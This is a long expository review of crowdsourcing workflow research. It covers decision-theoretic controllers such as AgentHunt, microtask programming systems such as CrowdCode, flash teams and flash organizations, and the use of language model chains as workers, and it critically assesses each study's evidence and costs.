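When voters disagree, the problem may be how the question is asked, so asking more people the same question may not help. Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *Dynamically Switching between Synergistic Workflows for Crowdsourcing*, built AgentHunt, a program that can switch to another way of asking. They tested it on labelling names in sentences, such as marking "Nixon" as a person and a politician.

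Workers could either choose the labels for a name directly or choose the matching Wikipedia article, from which the program took the labels. Choosing labels was slightly easier on average, but for Washington state, choosing the article was much easier. Workers choosing labels had to notice that the only correct one was "location", because a state is neither a county nor a town.

AgentHunt keeps a separate estimate of how difficult the current item is in each form. It starts with the form that is easier on average, and switches if the answers suggest that the other would be more informative. Dai and colleagues report the results for 106 names on MTurk, compared with a version of TurKontrol that could ask only for labels:

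| | Average answers bought | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHunt | 5.81 | 92.5% | 8 |
| TurKontrol | 4.21 | 85.8% | 15 |
| TurKontrol, set to spend more | 6.26 | 84.9% | 16 |

AgentHunt made half as many errors as TurKontrol for about the same money. Buying more answers in the same form did not make TurKontrol more accurate. However, the difference in errors was only eight names, and a single expert supplied the correct labels. The experiment also did not test a fixed workflow that asked some workers in each form, so it supports using both forms more than having a program decide when to switch.

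Preparing AgentHunt required 4,000 practice answers, which cost $60. Another version skipped this preparation and learned as it worked. It got 93.4 percent right but bought an average of 7.25 answers, and its net utility was not significantly different from that of the prepared version.

### Cutting the labour of building a taxonomy

Most of the labour in Cascade, the taxonomy-building workflow, goes into checking which categories fit which items. In *Crowdsourcing Multi-Label Classification for Taxonomy Creation*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld tried to do this with fewer votes. They asked 15 workers whether each of 33 categories fitted each of 100 items, then replayed the answers to compare different rules.

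Some of the savings needed no model of the workers. If a category needs four "yes" votes out of five, two "no" votes rule it out, so the program can stop asking without changing the result. If it needs only three, the program can save more votes by also stopping whenever the first two voters agree, though this occasionally changes the answer.

Their more advanced program also learned which categories tend to occur together. For example, if workers say an item is a person, it is more likely to be an actor and less likely to be a place. The program next asked workers about the category whose answer would on average reduce its uncertainty the most.

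| Rule | Votes per item | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Five votes per category, four needed | 165 | 0.75 |
| Four needed, stop when the result is settled | 72 | 0.75 |
| Three needed, stop when the result is settled | 102 | 0.84 |
| Three needed, also stop if the first two agree | 69 | 0.83 |
| Learned model chooses each question | 16 | about 0.76 |

A method gets a high F-score only if it finds most of the correct categories and adds few wrong ones. The learned model matched Cascade's rule with less than a tenth of the votes. But stopping once the result was settled achieved much of this saving without the model, cutting the votes to 72. Lowering the threshold from four votes to three also improved the results considerably.

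For each test item, the model was trained on five votes per category for the other 99 items. Those 16,335 votes are almost as many as the 16,500 that Cascade's rule would use for all 100 items. The saving of nine tenths therefore applies to a requester who already has a labelled collection and wants to add many more items.

The researchers also proposed a rule for when to stop collecting new categories. It estimates how many more would appear if workers made another *k* suggestions:

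*α*/(*N* + *α*) + *α*/(*N* + *α* + 1) + … + *α*/(*N* + *α* + *k* − 1).

*N* is the number of suggestions so far, and the program estimates *α* from how often new categories have appeared. If *N* is 160 and *α* is 20, five more suggestions would add about half a new category on average. The experiment used a fixed list of categories, so it did not test this rule.

### What the calculations assume

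TurKontrol starts each new worker at average accuracy and adjusts the estimate after each vote, so it doesn't need accuracy figures in advance. But it counts a vote as right only if the vote matches its own final decision. As in Dawid and Skene's method, a careful voter who is right when everyone else is wrong therefore gets a lower accuracy estimate.

The model assumes that voters' errors are independent only among voters facing a question of the same difficulty. This is more realistic than assuming that all errors are independent, because one voter's mistake may mean the question is hard, which makes mistakes by others more likely. However, the model assumes that voters do no worse than guess on even the hardest question, so it can't represent a misleading question that most people get wrong.

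The training data included such questions. On 20 pairs of descriptions, the model and a majority vote of 45 workers each chose the experts' preferred description about 80 percent of the time. Most of the errors were on four pairs for which most workers disagreed with the experts. On such a pair, more votes make the program more confident in the answer that the experts rejected. The model did better than majority voting when there were fewer votes, and with five it was about as accurate as a majority of eleven. A program that buys repeated answers from one language model could also grow more confident in a wrong answer, because those answers may share a mistake.

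The definition of quality can also mislead the program. A draft may be hard to improve because it is excellent or because workers do not know what is wrong with it. In Little and colleagues' experiment with blurred text, a wrong but plausible reading remained after eight more workers had worked on it, so the transcription would have high quality by TurKontrol's definition. A single scale also cannot distinguish an accurate description in clumsy English from a fluent one that invents a detail, although a requester may care much more about one fault than the other.

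The requester also has to put a price on quality. If a description is worth $25 times its quality, a 5-cent revision pays for itself once it raises quality by 0.002. If the description is worth only $1 times its quality, the revision has to raise quality by 0.05, so the program would stop much sooner. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that most requesters would find it hard to state the value of quality as a function, and suggested deriving the function from a budget or a target accuracy.

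### Why the method stayed with narrow tasks

The successful experiments involved short descriptions, yes-or-no judgments and choices from a list. In these tasks, a program can learn from many similar items and summarise what it needs to know in a few numbers. *Crowdsourcing Control*, another paper by Lin, Mausam and Weld, pointed out that existing methods for combining workers' answers assumed that the requester knew every possible answer in advance. In many tasks, workers give free responses, so there is no complete list of answers to assign probabilities to.

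Larger jobs also make planning much harder. For TurKontrol, each extra step of looking ahead took about ten times as much computation. Dai and colleagues also tried planning with a table of possible beliefs about the two drafts. When they divided the quality scale four times as finely, the table grew from 3,577 entries to 809,420. An article with ten sections would need quality estimates for all ten and for how well they fitted together.

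These programs also do not account for how sections fit together, because they assign each result a value separately and add up the values. A second section on the history of New York may be excellent by itself but add nothing to an article that already has one. A program that evaluated it alone could keep paying to improve a section that does not belong in the article.

Dai and colleagues planned Clowder, a general controller that would turn any workflow into a decision problem. Clowder would still have needed a model of how workers perform each type of task. A requester who wants a single article or program has few similar examples to build such models from, and may learn what the job requires only while people are doing it.

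## Writing software through microtasks

Programmers often discover what a program needs only while writing it. While working on one part, they may find that it needs another part or that a finished part has to change. A requester therefore cannot plan all the steps in advance, although CrowdForge's designers did so for articles.

Most programs consist of functions, which are named pieces of code that take inputs and return a result. One function can use another by calling it. To write the call, a programmer needs to know only the other function's interface, meaning its name, its inputs and what it returns. This makes a function a natural size for a microtask. But changing an interface creates work elsewhere. If a function that calculates delivery charges starts to need the parcel's weight, every function that calls it has to supply the weight. Members of an ordinary team learn about such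 connections over time, but workers who come and go cannot rely on that knowledge, as LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues point out in *Ask the Crowd*.

### How CrowdCode divides a program

*Microtask Programming* (LaToza, Towne and colleagues, 2014) presented CrowdCode, a website where a crowd writes JavaScript functions for a larger program. The client, the developer requesting the work, describes the first few functions and the types of data they use. CrowdCode records which functions call one another and which tests belong to each, and creates new microtasks whenever something changes.

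Suppose a client wants a function for the game of checkers, *isLegalMove*, that returns "true" if a move is allowed. A player can jump over an opponent's piece, so the function has to check the square in between. The first worker writes the rest of the function and leaves a note, called a pseudocall, describing the missing check. The job might then proceed as follows:

| Microtask | What the workers do | Number |
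|---|---|---|
| Write Function | Write *isLegalMove*, with a pseudocall for the missing check | 1 |
| Write Test Cases | List three situations to test, such as a jump over an opposing king | 1 |
| Write Test | Turn each situation into exact inputs and the correct result | 3 |
| Reuse Search | Look for an existing function that does the check, and find none | 1 |
| Write Function Description | Describe a new function, *isOpponentAt*, that takes a board and a square | 1 |
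| Write Call | Replace the pseudocall with a call to *isOpponentAt* | 1 |
| The same steps for the new function | Write *isOpponentAt*, list two test cases and write the tests | 4 |
| Updates | Adjust the call and the two tests after the interface changes | 3 |
| Debug | Fix a fault that affects both functions | 2 |

The worker writing *isOpponentAt* realises that the function depends on whose turn it is, and adds the player as a parameter. The function that calls *isOpponentAt* and the tests for *isOpponentAt* then need updating, so CrowdCode sends a message to each of them. Each message creates a microtask that shows a worker what has changed.

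Once *isLegalMove* has no gaps left and its tests are ready, CrowdCode runs them. Suppose the test for jumping over a king fails. The worker who gets the Debug microtask cannot see the code of *isOpponentAt*, but can see that it returned "false" for a square with an opposing king on it. The worker changes that result to "true", and the test passes. CrowdCode turns the correction into a new test for *isOpponentAt*. That test fails, so another worker gets the function to fix. Workers can trace a fault through a whole program this way, although each sees only one function.

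The two short functions take 17 microtasks in this example, not counting the automatic test runs.

CrowdCode allows only one open microtask per function or test and queues the rest, so two people never edit the same code at once. The researchers had first tried giving workers debugging tasks that covered several functions, but these were hard to manage because other workers kept changing the functions while someone was looking for the fault.

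### What the first crowd produced

LaToza and colleagues tested CrowdCode with 12 people from their university who had or were studying for graduate degrees in computing or related fields. Participants sat in separate rooms and spent about 75 minutes each programming the rules of checkers. In 14.25 person-hours they wrote 480 lines of code in 16 functions, along with 61 tests, but did not finish. The researchers did not report how much of the code worked or how long participants spent understanding a function before they changed it. One participant liked having less context to keep in mind, while others wanted to see more of the program.

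The study and earlier trials also revealed problems with the workflow. Some workers specified the wrong data type when describing a new function, and the workers who wrote its tests had to use that type because they couldn't ask for a correction. Some participants had nothing to do at the start of the session because the people writing the first two functions took so long.

LaToza, Di Lecce and colleagues (2019), in a second paper called *Microtask Programming*, described a new version of CrowdCode with several changes:

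| Problem in earlier versions | Change |
|---|---|
| Workers stayed on one function too long, in one case for 66 minutes | A limit of ten minutes and ten additional statements per microtask |
| Workers could not correct a mistake in the material they received | They can report it, which creates a microtask to fix it |
| Correcting a typing error in a description sent messages to every caller | Only a new name or new parameters send messages |
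| Later workers inherited other people's mistakes | Another worker reviews most contributions and can send them back |

Fourteen developers tried this version in two groups, and each group spent five hours on part of a drawing program. One function, *createAction*, had to turn a mouse click into an action. One worker wrote the code for moving a shape and left notes where the code for drawing lines and rectangles should go. A second worker reorganised the function, and a third replaced the notes with code.

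Neither group finished. The researchers then repaired each group's code until it passed tests the participants had never seen. For the first group, they changed 3 percent of the code and added another 3 percent. For the second, they changed 12 percent and added 25 percent, including two functions participants had requested but not written.

The two groups spent 44 hours on the microtasks they submitted and produced 490 lines of program code, or about 11 lines an hour. Reviews took 37 percent of this time, writing tests took 22 percent, and writing and editing functions took only 17 percent. Participants took a median of about five and a half minutes on a microtask when its type was new to them, and a minute and a half otherwise. The longer time includes reading a tutorial, so the difference does not show how long people needed to understand the code itself.

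The participants wrote about six times as many lines of tests as of program code. Reviewers judged the workers who listed test cases on thoroughness, but other workers had to write the tests, so nobody had a reason to keep the list short. The workers who wrote a function and those who wrote its tests also sometimes understood its description differently, and someone then had to find out who was right.

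### One worker for each behaviour

In *Crowdsourced Behavior-Driven Development*, Aghayi, LaToza and colleagues (2019) tried to prevent these conflicts by having the same person write the test and the code. They divided each function into behaviours, which are single things it must do, such as rejecting a date in the wrong format. A worker picks a missing behaviour, writes a test for it, then writes and debugs the code. If the code calls a function that does not exist yet, the worker can type in the result it should return. Another worker then reviews the contribution.

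In pilot tests, the researchers accepted only error-free work. Participants often used up the full 15 minutes and lost everything they had written, so the researchers let workers submit unfinished code for others to continue.

Nine developers used the system to build the part of a to-do list application that stores and retrieves tasks. The researchers checked their code with 34 hidden tests, one for each behaviour, and 27 passed. One missing condition caused four of the seven failures. Participants submitted their first microtask after an average of 24 minutes, and the median time to test, write and debug a behaviour was about four minutes.

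They wrote fewer than two lines of tests for every line of program code, a much lower ratio than in the CrowdCode study. They still produced only about ten lines of program code per hour spent on submitted work. The two studies involved different programs, and Aghayi and colleagues had no one build the to-do application with the older workflow. The results therefore do not establish that the new division of work reduced conflicts.

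### A comparison with developers working alone

None of these studies compared microtasks with ordinary programming. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza (2022) made the first direct comparison they knew of. They randomly assigned 28 developers to work either alone with their usual tools or in one of two crowds of seven using the behaviour-based system. Everyone had 205 minutes to work on the same part of an online shop, and they tested the results for 39 behaviours.

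| | Working alone | Crowd of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Correct behaviours per session | 5.3 | 29.5 |
| Correct behaviours per developer per hour | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Minutes until a developer's first line of code | 52 | 39 |
| Minutes until a developer's first finished task | 164 | 44 |
| Lines of code in that task | 51 | 7 |
| Code quality, rated from 1 to 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

The crowds got more done in the same time than people working alone, but less per person. Participants earned $20 an hour for a four-hour session, so each correct behaviour cost about $15 from someone working alone and $19 from a crowd. The crowds' higher cost included writing an average of 775 lines of tests per session, while people working alone wrote almost none. The difference in quality ratings could easily be due to chance, since there were only two crowds.

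Crowd members finished their first task much sooner mainly because it was much smaller. The time until the first line of code is a fairer measure of how quickly people got started, and it differed by only 13 minutes.

The experiment did not include an ordinary team of seven, like the teams other researchers have hired to build software. Seven people who were as productive together as alone would have completed 37 of the 39 behaviours. A real team would lose some of that output to coordination, but the experiment cannot show whether it would lose more than the crowds did.

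Other differences between the groups could have affected the result in either direction. The crowds were given the interface of every function, while those working alone had to write their own and worked through a remote connection to the researchers' laptop, which may have slowed them down. But the crowds had to learn an unfamiliar system.

### Finding faults in existing code

Searching for a fault is easier to divide than writing a program, because the code already exists and a failed test shows what is wrong. In *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization*, Adriano and van der Hoek (2016) used eight functions from open-source projects, each 7 to 78 lines long and containing one known fault. A program generated questions about small parts of each function, such as whether a particular loop might be related to the failure. Each question went to 20 MTurk workers who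 had passed a short programming test.

For all eight faults, the combined answers correctly picked out at least one question that covered the faulty lines. The most precise filter left out the answers to certain types of question, and the remaining answers pointed to all ten faulty lines and 24 correct ones. A programmer would then have to read 34 lines instead of 211. The researchers compared many such filters on the same eight faults, so the best one may do less well on new code.

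Of the groups that located the faults, the one with the fewest workers and answers consisted of non-students with perfect scores on the programming test. Their answers pointed to more lines than the most precise filter did.

Workers earned a dollar for three questions, so 20 answers to one question cost about $6.70. Asking about ten parts of a function would cost about $67, and a programmer might find a fault in 30 lines of code for less. The experiment also left out faults that involve several functions, which workers would need to see more of the program to find.

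### What tests can check, and who designs the interfaces

In software, interfaces and tests replace some of the global context that other crowd workers lack. A programmer with a good test can find out in seconds whether a function does what its callers expect, without reading the rest of the program or waiting for anyone to vote, whereas someone writing one section of an essay cannot easily tell whether it fits the sections that other people are writing.

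A worker who misunderstands a function can write a wrong test for it. In CrowdCode, different people usually wrote the tests and the code, so a misreading by one of them often showed up as a failed test. When the same worker writes both, as in the behaviour-based system, a misreading can produce a wrong test and code that passes it, and only the reviewer might notice. Tests also do little to check whether code is easy to read or repeats work done elsewhere. CrowdCode could handle only functions that workers could judge entirely by their results, which ruled out code that draws on a screen or changes data shared by the whole program.

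Someone has to design an interface before workers can rely on it. LaToza and colleagues had the client define all the data types in CrowdCode, because changing one could affect every function that used it and no worker saw the whole program. In the behaviour-based system, a worker who found that a function lacked a parameter could not add it, so work on that function stopped until the client solved the problem.

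Aghayi and LaToza did not measure this design effort in their experiment, but they describe an industrial project in which a designer and an engineer spent two weeks preparing the work. Six people then took four weeks to build a web application. If everyone worked full-time, preparation took one-seventh of the total labour, though some of the preparation was design work that any project would need.

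*Large-Scale Microtask Programming* (2020) reports a successful trial at the telecommunications company NTT that produced 8,000 lines of code in 14 functions. That is an average of more than 570 lines per function, compared with about 17 in the to-do application. Unless the total includes tests or other code, the functions were far too long for a new worker to read in a few minutes.

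## Hiring a structured team instead of running a fixed workflow

The microtask programming systems gave skilled developers small pieces of work. Another group of researchers, mostly at Stanford University, hired designers, programmers and illustrators by the hour from freelance markets, organised them into temporary teams and gave them much larger pieces.

Retelny (2017), in *Expert crowdsourcing with flash teams and organizations*, gave two reasons for moving away from microtasks: goals such as web design require deep knowledge, and they do not divide into independent pieces that anyone could do. Hiring experts to carry out a fixed workflow can address the lack of knowledge, but they will still struggle if the work cannot be divided in advance. Retelny's group first had experts follow a planned workflow, then let them change the plan.

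### Blocks, roles and handoffs

*Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2014) introduced the flash team, a temporary group of experts who work through a linked series of tasks. Each task, or block, specifies what the expert receives, what they should do with it, how long it should take and what they hand over. The requester makes one person responsible for each block. If three developers share a block, one of them coordinates the others and makes sure they finish on time.

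The researchers' main example turned a rough sketch of an app into a working prototype:

| Block | Who does it | What they receive | What they hand over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockup | Interface designer | Sketch | Simple drawings of each screen |
| Usability review | User researcher | Mockup | List of likely problems |
| Revised mockup | Interface designer | Mockup and list | Improved drawings |
| Prototype | One to three developers | Improved drawings | Working web app |
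| User study | User researcher | Web app | Report on at least three people trying it |
| Revised prototype | One to three developers | Web app and report | Corrected web app |

A program called Foundry managed the team. It showed everyone the whole timeline and gave them a chat window and a shared folder. When someone finished a block, Foundry prompted the next expert to start. If a block ran late, Foundry requested a new estimate from the person responsible, recalculated the later start times and emailed everyone affected.

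Foundry could also suggest a new team. Each block had labels for its input and output, so a planning program could search for the shortest chain of existing blocks from one to the other, such as from a photograph to a three-dimensional game character. Matching labels do not guarantee that the work will fit together. For example, an illustrator's drawing for an e-book might show a character only from the front, but the next expert needs to see the back too. The requester therefore had to review the suggested team before hiring it.

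A requester could save time by adding people to a block or letting the next block start on partial results. The first app the researchers commissioned was built one block at a time, which took 31.5 hours of active time and cost $744. The second used up to three developers and overlapping blocks, and took 18 hours and cost $1,270. The apps were different, so the comparison only roughly indicates what the extra speed cost. In their largest trial, nine flash teams built a prototype website for online courses, with three short lessons, for $3,801.

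### Flash teams against self-managed teams

Retelny and colleagues then compared flash teams with teams that planned their own work. They hired 22 experts from the freelance site oDesk, with an average rating of 4.66 out of 5, and randomly assigned them to six teams. Each team had to turn a sketch into a web app for planning parties. The researchers asked all six to follow the usual design process of making, testing and revising prototypes, and to finish within 13 hours.

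All six teams had Foundry's chat and shared folder. The three flash teams also had the blocks, the responsible individuals and the notifications. The other three saw a single long task and decided how to divide it.

| | Flash teams | Self-managed teams |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of work, by team | 11.0, 13.9, 14.2 | 14.5, 27.5, 29.3 |
| Average hours of work | 13.0 | 23.8 |
| Average hours from start to finish | 21.8 | 28.8 |
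| Average cost | $264 | $455 |

Every flash team used fewer hours of work than every self-managed team. There are 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three, so this result would arise by chance one time in 20 if the method made no difference. The researchers reported this as *p* = 0.05, the lowest value their one-sided test could give with so few teams.

Members of the self-managed teams often made up extra work while waiting for colleagues, especially the designers, who spent 2.4 times as long as designers in flash teams. The self-managed teams also skipped steps, for example testing early mockups with users but never evaluating the finished app. When people quit one team, a replacement developer had to start from scratch because nobody was left to explain the earlier work.

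Only one team, a self-managed one, finished within 13 hours of elapsed time. It used more than 29 hours of work and cost $613. The researchers described a self-managed team, probably this one, that worked together throughout and produced a high-quality app at great expense. They judged all six apps to be above an acceptable standard but reported no quality scores, so it is unclear whether the extra money bought a better app.

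The experiment tested a plan, a named person in charge of each part, and automatic notifications as a package. A written list of the blocks might have given the self-managed teams much of the benefit. The researchers had already run this workflow on three other apps, and they did not count the time spent designing it. They suggested that later studies compare flash teams with teams led by a human project manager.

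### Structures that members can change

The party-planning app suited a plan made in advance because the researchers knew from the start what the team had to produce. When they tried flash teams on more open-ended goals, the teams "kept failing", according to *Flash Organizations* (2017) by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues. The researchers concluded that nobody could fully divide such goals before work began.

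Their alternative, the flash organization, gives people roles in a hierarchy instead of steps in a sequence. The researchers took the idea from film crews, whose members may never have met but know what a director or a sound recordist does. A leader sets the goal and defines roles, such as "Android developer", and can put a team lead in charge of several people. Tasks still have inputs, outputs and deadlines, but members can propose changes to the tasks, the roles and the hierarchy.

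The method for changing the plan comes from software development. Someone who wants to add a testing team copies the current plan, edits the copy and submits it as a "pull request" to the person one level above them. If that person approves, Foundry merges the changes into the main plan and advertises any new roles.

Others may change the main plan after a worker copies it. If a role appears in the worker's copy but not in the current plan, either the worker added it or someone else deleted it. To determine which happened, Foundry compares both versions with the plan as it was when the worker copied it. If one person has edited a task that another has deleted, the reviewer decides what to do.

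Foundry also hired people automatically from Upwork, the freelance market that succeeded oDesk. Applicants first completed a test task lasting one to three hours, and an expert decided whether to add them to a list for their skill. When a role opened, Foundry emailed everyone on the relevant list, and the first to respond had ten minutes to accept. The median hire took just under 14 minutes, not counting the earlier testing, compared with 15 hours when leaders interviewed and chose people themselves.

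### Three projects and 566 changes

Valentine and colleagues recruited three outside leaders and gave each a budget and a six-week deadline. A medical student wanted an app that ambulance crews could use to send details of injured patients to a hospital. A team of game makers wanted a storytelling card game. A member of a technology lab at the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning client workshops.

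| | Ambulance app | Card game | Workshop website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $46,191 | $6,650 | $36,604 |
| Changes to the structure | 335 | 113 | 118 |
| Share made by the leader | 7% | 21% | 67% |
| Share made by team leads | 93% | 48% | 18% |
| Share made by other members | 0% | 31% | 15% |

Together, the projects employed 93 people for 3,261 hours, at an average of about $27 an hour. They completed 639 tasks, with almost one change per task. But a request for more time counted as a change just as a new team did, so the total is a poor measure of how drastically the plans changed.

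The paper's text attributes 9.4 percent of the changes to leaders and 22.4 percent to ordinary members. It seems to have swapped these figures, since those for the separate projects show the reverse. Ordinary members therefore made fewer than one change in ten. Most changes came from team leads, who had more authority and probably knew more about the rest of the project.

Some changes were substantial. Tests with ambulance crews showed that an early version of the app did not suit patients with severe injuries. The leader sketched a new design, and team leads added 15 tasks to build it. The leader also realised that the app might have to comply with American medical privacy law. Upwork had nobody with that expertise, so he hired a security engineer in Egypt to study the law and put the engineer in touch with a university compliance officer.

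The game makers hired 12 poets to write verses for the cards, found that the verses lacked a consistent tone, and hired another poet to unify them. With a week left, they decided to add a mobile app for recording players' stories, which required a new team.

All three leaders were satisfied with the results. For each product, three independent experts judged that it met its goal and was of at least average quality for a project of its size. But the workshop project was scaled back when it risked missing its budget and deadline, and a goal is easier to meet if it can be changed along the way.

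The researchers wanted to show that a flash organization could complete such projects, and three successes are reasonable evidence that it could. They did not set out to show that it was better than other methods and had no control group, so an ordinary agency with the same budget might have done as well or better.

The system also had problems. Once people were fixing small bugs, they stopped recording every task in Foundry and coordinated directly. Some workers wished the leaders had planned more carefully and changed things less often. Leaders also kept rehiring the same people, which saved having to explain the project again. As a result, the teams gradually lost some of their anonymity, although roles had let people work together without knowing each other.

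### The case against fixed workflows

In *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough* (2017), Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine drew on experience with expert crowds to argue that a workflow alone is not enough for complex work. Such work brings unforeseen problems and opportunities, and responding to them well often means changing the plan, but a workflow fixes the plan in advance and gives each person only one part of it.

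1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a set of study notes on the paper, describes workers who saw a better way to proceed but whose workflow kept them from taking it. The workflow also encouraged them to focus on their own step rather than the final product. Teams organised by role could discuss a problem and change course together.

According to 1cademy (2021), people working early in a sequence sometimes made decisions that did not suit the later steps, partly because they communicated so little with the people doing those steps. If someone dropped out, everyone after them had to wait for a replacement. In the 2014 experiment, however, flash teams replaced people quickly, while a self-managed team suffered badly when members left. A clearly defined block is easier for a stranger to take over, even if others have to wait.

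The researchers still saw some use for structure. 1cademy's *Workflows Encode the Best Practices* (2021) explains that role-based teams planned inconsistently, did things in the wrong order and left out essential steps. The self-managed teams had made similar mistakes in 2014. A fixed workflow therefore keeps a team from overlooking what its designer knew, but a flexible structure helps when that knowledge was insufficient.

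### Could a better workflow adapt?

A defender of workflows can reply that these failures came from bad plans. A good designer would include user tests, time for revisions and a way to replace people who leave. The three flash organizations offer some cases on which to test this reply:

| What happened | Could a designer have planned for it? |
|---|---|
| Users showed that the ambulance app did not suit severe injuries | Partly: a loop could require testing and revision, but someone still had to decide what the 15 new tasks were |
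| The leader realised that privacy law might apply | Yes, if the designer knew medical software |
| The poems lacked a consistent tone | Yes: someone could have edited them all from the start |
| The game makers decided to add an app | No: they changed what they wanted |

At least two of the four surprises came from gaps in the designer's knowledge rather than from a limit on all workflows. A designer can also plan for many possible surprises if each has its own remedy. Ten events that may or may not happen have 1,024 possible combinations, but ten separate branches can handle them all. Planning becomes much harder when the remedies affect one another. For example, a new privacy rule might change both the database and the way the team can run its user tests.

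Another reply is that software could adjust the workflow during the work. In *Human Intelligence Needs Artificial Intelligence*, Weld, Mausam and Dai argued that AI methods could make complex workflows much easier to create and manage. Their system TurKontrol could decide whether to buy another vote or revision. But it could choose only from actions its designers had listed, so it could not have proposed a privacy review unless they had included one. Foundry's planner could combine old blocks in a new order, but it had the same limit.

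Dorn, Taylor and Dustdar (2012), in *Flexible Social Workflows*, proposed a more general approach that describes the people in a collaboration, and the links that coordinate them, as parts of an architecture. Software could then work out how flexible a workflow was and which changes would be appropriate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues list adaptable structures among the ways designers encourage creative results.

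The most convincing reply is to let workers change the workflow. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists suggestions from Retelny, Bernstein and Valentine, including a "panic button" for reporting a badly designed task and a way to send work back to an earlier stage. A project manager would handle both. 1cademy's *Supporting Open-Ended Adaptation in Future Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists workflows that workers design and keep revising themselves.

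This reply largely accepts the objection. A flash organization still has tasks with inputs and outputs, so one could call it a workflow that its members can edit. The argument is strong against a plan that nobody can change during the work, but much weaker if people can revise it.

It is still unclear how much freedom a team needs to revise its workflow. The failed pilots with flash teams are evidence against fixed plans, but Valentine and colleagues mention them only briefly. A direct test would give similar expert teams the same project and the same surprise halfway through, such as a new legal requirement. Some teams would have a fixed workflow, some would have a fixed workflow plus a panic button and a project manager, and others could change anything with a team lead's approval. Running the project without the surprise as well could show what disadvantages flexibility has when a team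 does not need it.

### Skill, shared context and authority

Compared with an MTurk workflow, a flash organization has more skilled workers, lets them see more of the project, and gives some of them the authority to change it. Its success does not show which of these differences mattered most. Several experiments separate them to some extent:

| Comparison | Skill | Shared context | Authority over the plan |
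|---|---|---|---|
| Flash teams and self-managed teams | Similar | Same chat and folder, but only flash teams received a detailed plan | Greater in self-managed teams |
| Crowds writing software in microtasks and developers working alone | Similar | Greater for those working alone | Greater for those working alone |
| Mobi with and without its to-do list | Similar | Greater with the list | Same |

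The trip-planning system Mobi provides the clearest evidence about context. Its to-do list helped workers finish small plans in fewer tasks, although they were no more skilled than workers who didn't have the list.

The flash team experiment suggests that authority alone is not enough. The self-managed teams could plan however they liked, but they used more labour and skipped important steps. Authority may be more useful to someone who knows the whole project and has led projects before, which fits the large share of changes that came from team leads.

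None of these comparisons isolates the effect of skill, because none gave the same blocks to both experts and ordinary crowd workers. Some steps require skill, since someone who cannot program will not produce a working app even from a clear description. Skill may also reduce the need for other kinds of support, because an experienced developer can often guess what a vague request means and notice when something is missing.

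How people coordinate may matter too. In the field study *teams vs crowds*, researchers randomly assigned people to teams for a problem-solving task. Teams whose members contributed in bursts tended to produce better solutions, perhaps because members were paying attention to the problem at the same time. But the researchers did not assign teams to work in bursts, so good progress may have caused the bursts instead.

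A full experiment would vary skill, context and authority separately, giving eight combinations. Teams in the 2014 experiment cost about $360 on average, so running ten teams for each combination would cost around $29,000 in wages, less than was spent on the ambulance app. Some combinations would require giving people authority over a plan while showing them only a small part of it, which would be harder than paying for the experiment.

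### AI as recruiter and manager

In their book *Flash Teams* (2025), Valentine and Bernstein present the approach to managers as a way to recruit the right people from around the world within minutes and change direction when something unexpected happens. They also recommend using AI to help recruit, adapt and manage teams. A 2025 article of the same name from Stanford's institute for human-centered AI describes the book as a new model for organising work. The book uses "flash team" more broadly than the 2017 paper, which attributed the ability to change course only to flash organizations.

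The earlier studies support only part of this advice. They show that software can hire quickly from a list of tested people, pass work between them and keep a changing plan up to date. In the three large projects, people still set the goals, judged the work and decided which changes to accept. An AI manager that took over those decisions would need to notice problems that nobody had listed, as the medical student did when he asked about privacy law.

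## Using language models as the workers

A program that posts microtasks to people can send the same instructions to a large language model (LLM) instead. An LLM chain is a workflow in which each step is a separate call to such a model, with one prompt and one response. The designer does not have to wait for workers to accept a task, and a short call usually costs less than the few cents a worker earned per task.

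*AI Chains* (2022) was an early comparison of crowd workflows and chains of language model calls. According to *LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), both divide a job and combine the results, and both suffer from cascading errors and conflicts between parallel pieces. But crowd workflows keep each task short because people have limited time and attention, while chains compensate for a model's limited reasoning and its sensitivity to the wording of a prompt. Models differ in these weaknesses, so a step that one model needs may be a waste of money with its successor.

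Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that nine of the 39 papers on chains they reviewed used only a simple sequence of steps, compared with one of the 68 on crowds. Crowd researchers more often had several workers do the same step, or had workers evaluate and improve one another's results. They also tended to compare their costs with an expert's, while researchers building chains usually compared theirs with the cost of a single call to the model. A chain always costs more than a single call, so it is worth using only if it produces a better result.

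### Students rebuild seven crowd workflows

Wu and colleagues tested whether a language model could carry out crowd workflows through a course assignment at Carnegie Mellon University. Each of 20 students chose one of seven published workflows and wrote a chain of prompts for its steps, using OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which newer models have long since surpassed. Each student also wrote a single prompt for the whole job and compared it with the chain on at least three test cases. Classmates judged whether each chain correctly reproduced the original workflow, and the student who wrote the chain judged whether it beat the single prompt on most of the test cases.

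| Workflow | Sample task | Versions | Correct copies | Better than one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map-reduce, from CrowdForge | Write an essay | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HumorTool | Write satire | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Iterative process | Brainstorm | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Sorting in microtasks | Sort a list | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Find-fix-verify, from Soylent | Shorten text | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Recursive division, from Turkomatic | Write an essay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
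| Task Paraphrase | Label the roles in a sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rows add up to 19 versions, one fewer than the number of students, and ten of the 19 beat the single prompt. This is weak evidence either way, because the students picked their own test cases and criteria and rated their own work. The assignment shows that a model could carry out all seven workflows, but provides little evidence about which were worth the extra calls.

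The three students who rebuilt find-fix-verify each designed a different Verify step. One mostly kept the original vote. Another used the step to correct grammatical errors introduced by the shortening, reasoning that a model does not vary and make errors the way people do. Wu and colleagues disagreed because the same prompt can produce different answers each time. They suggested treating those answers as votes from several workers.

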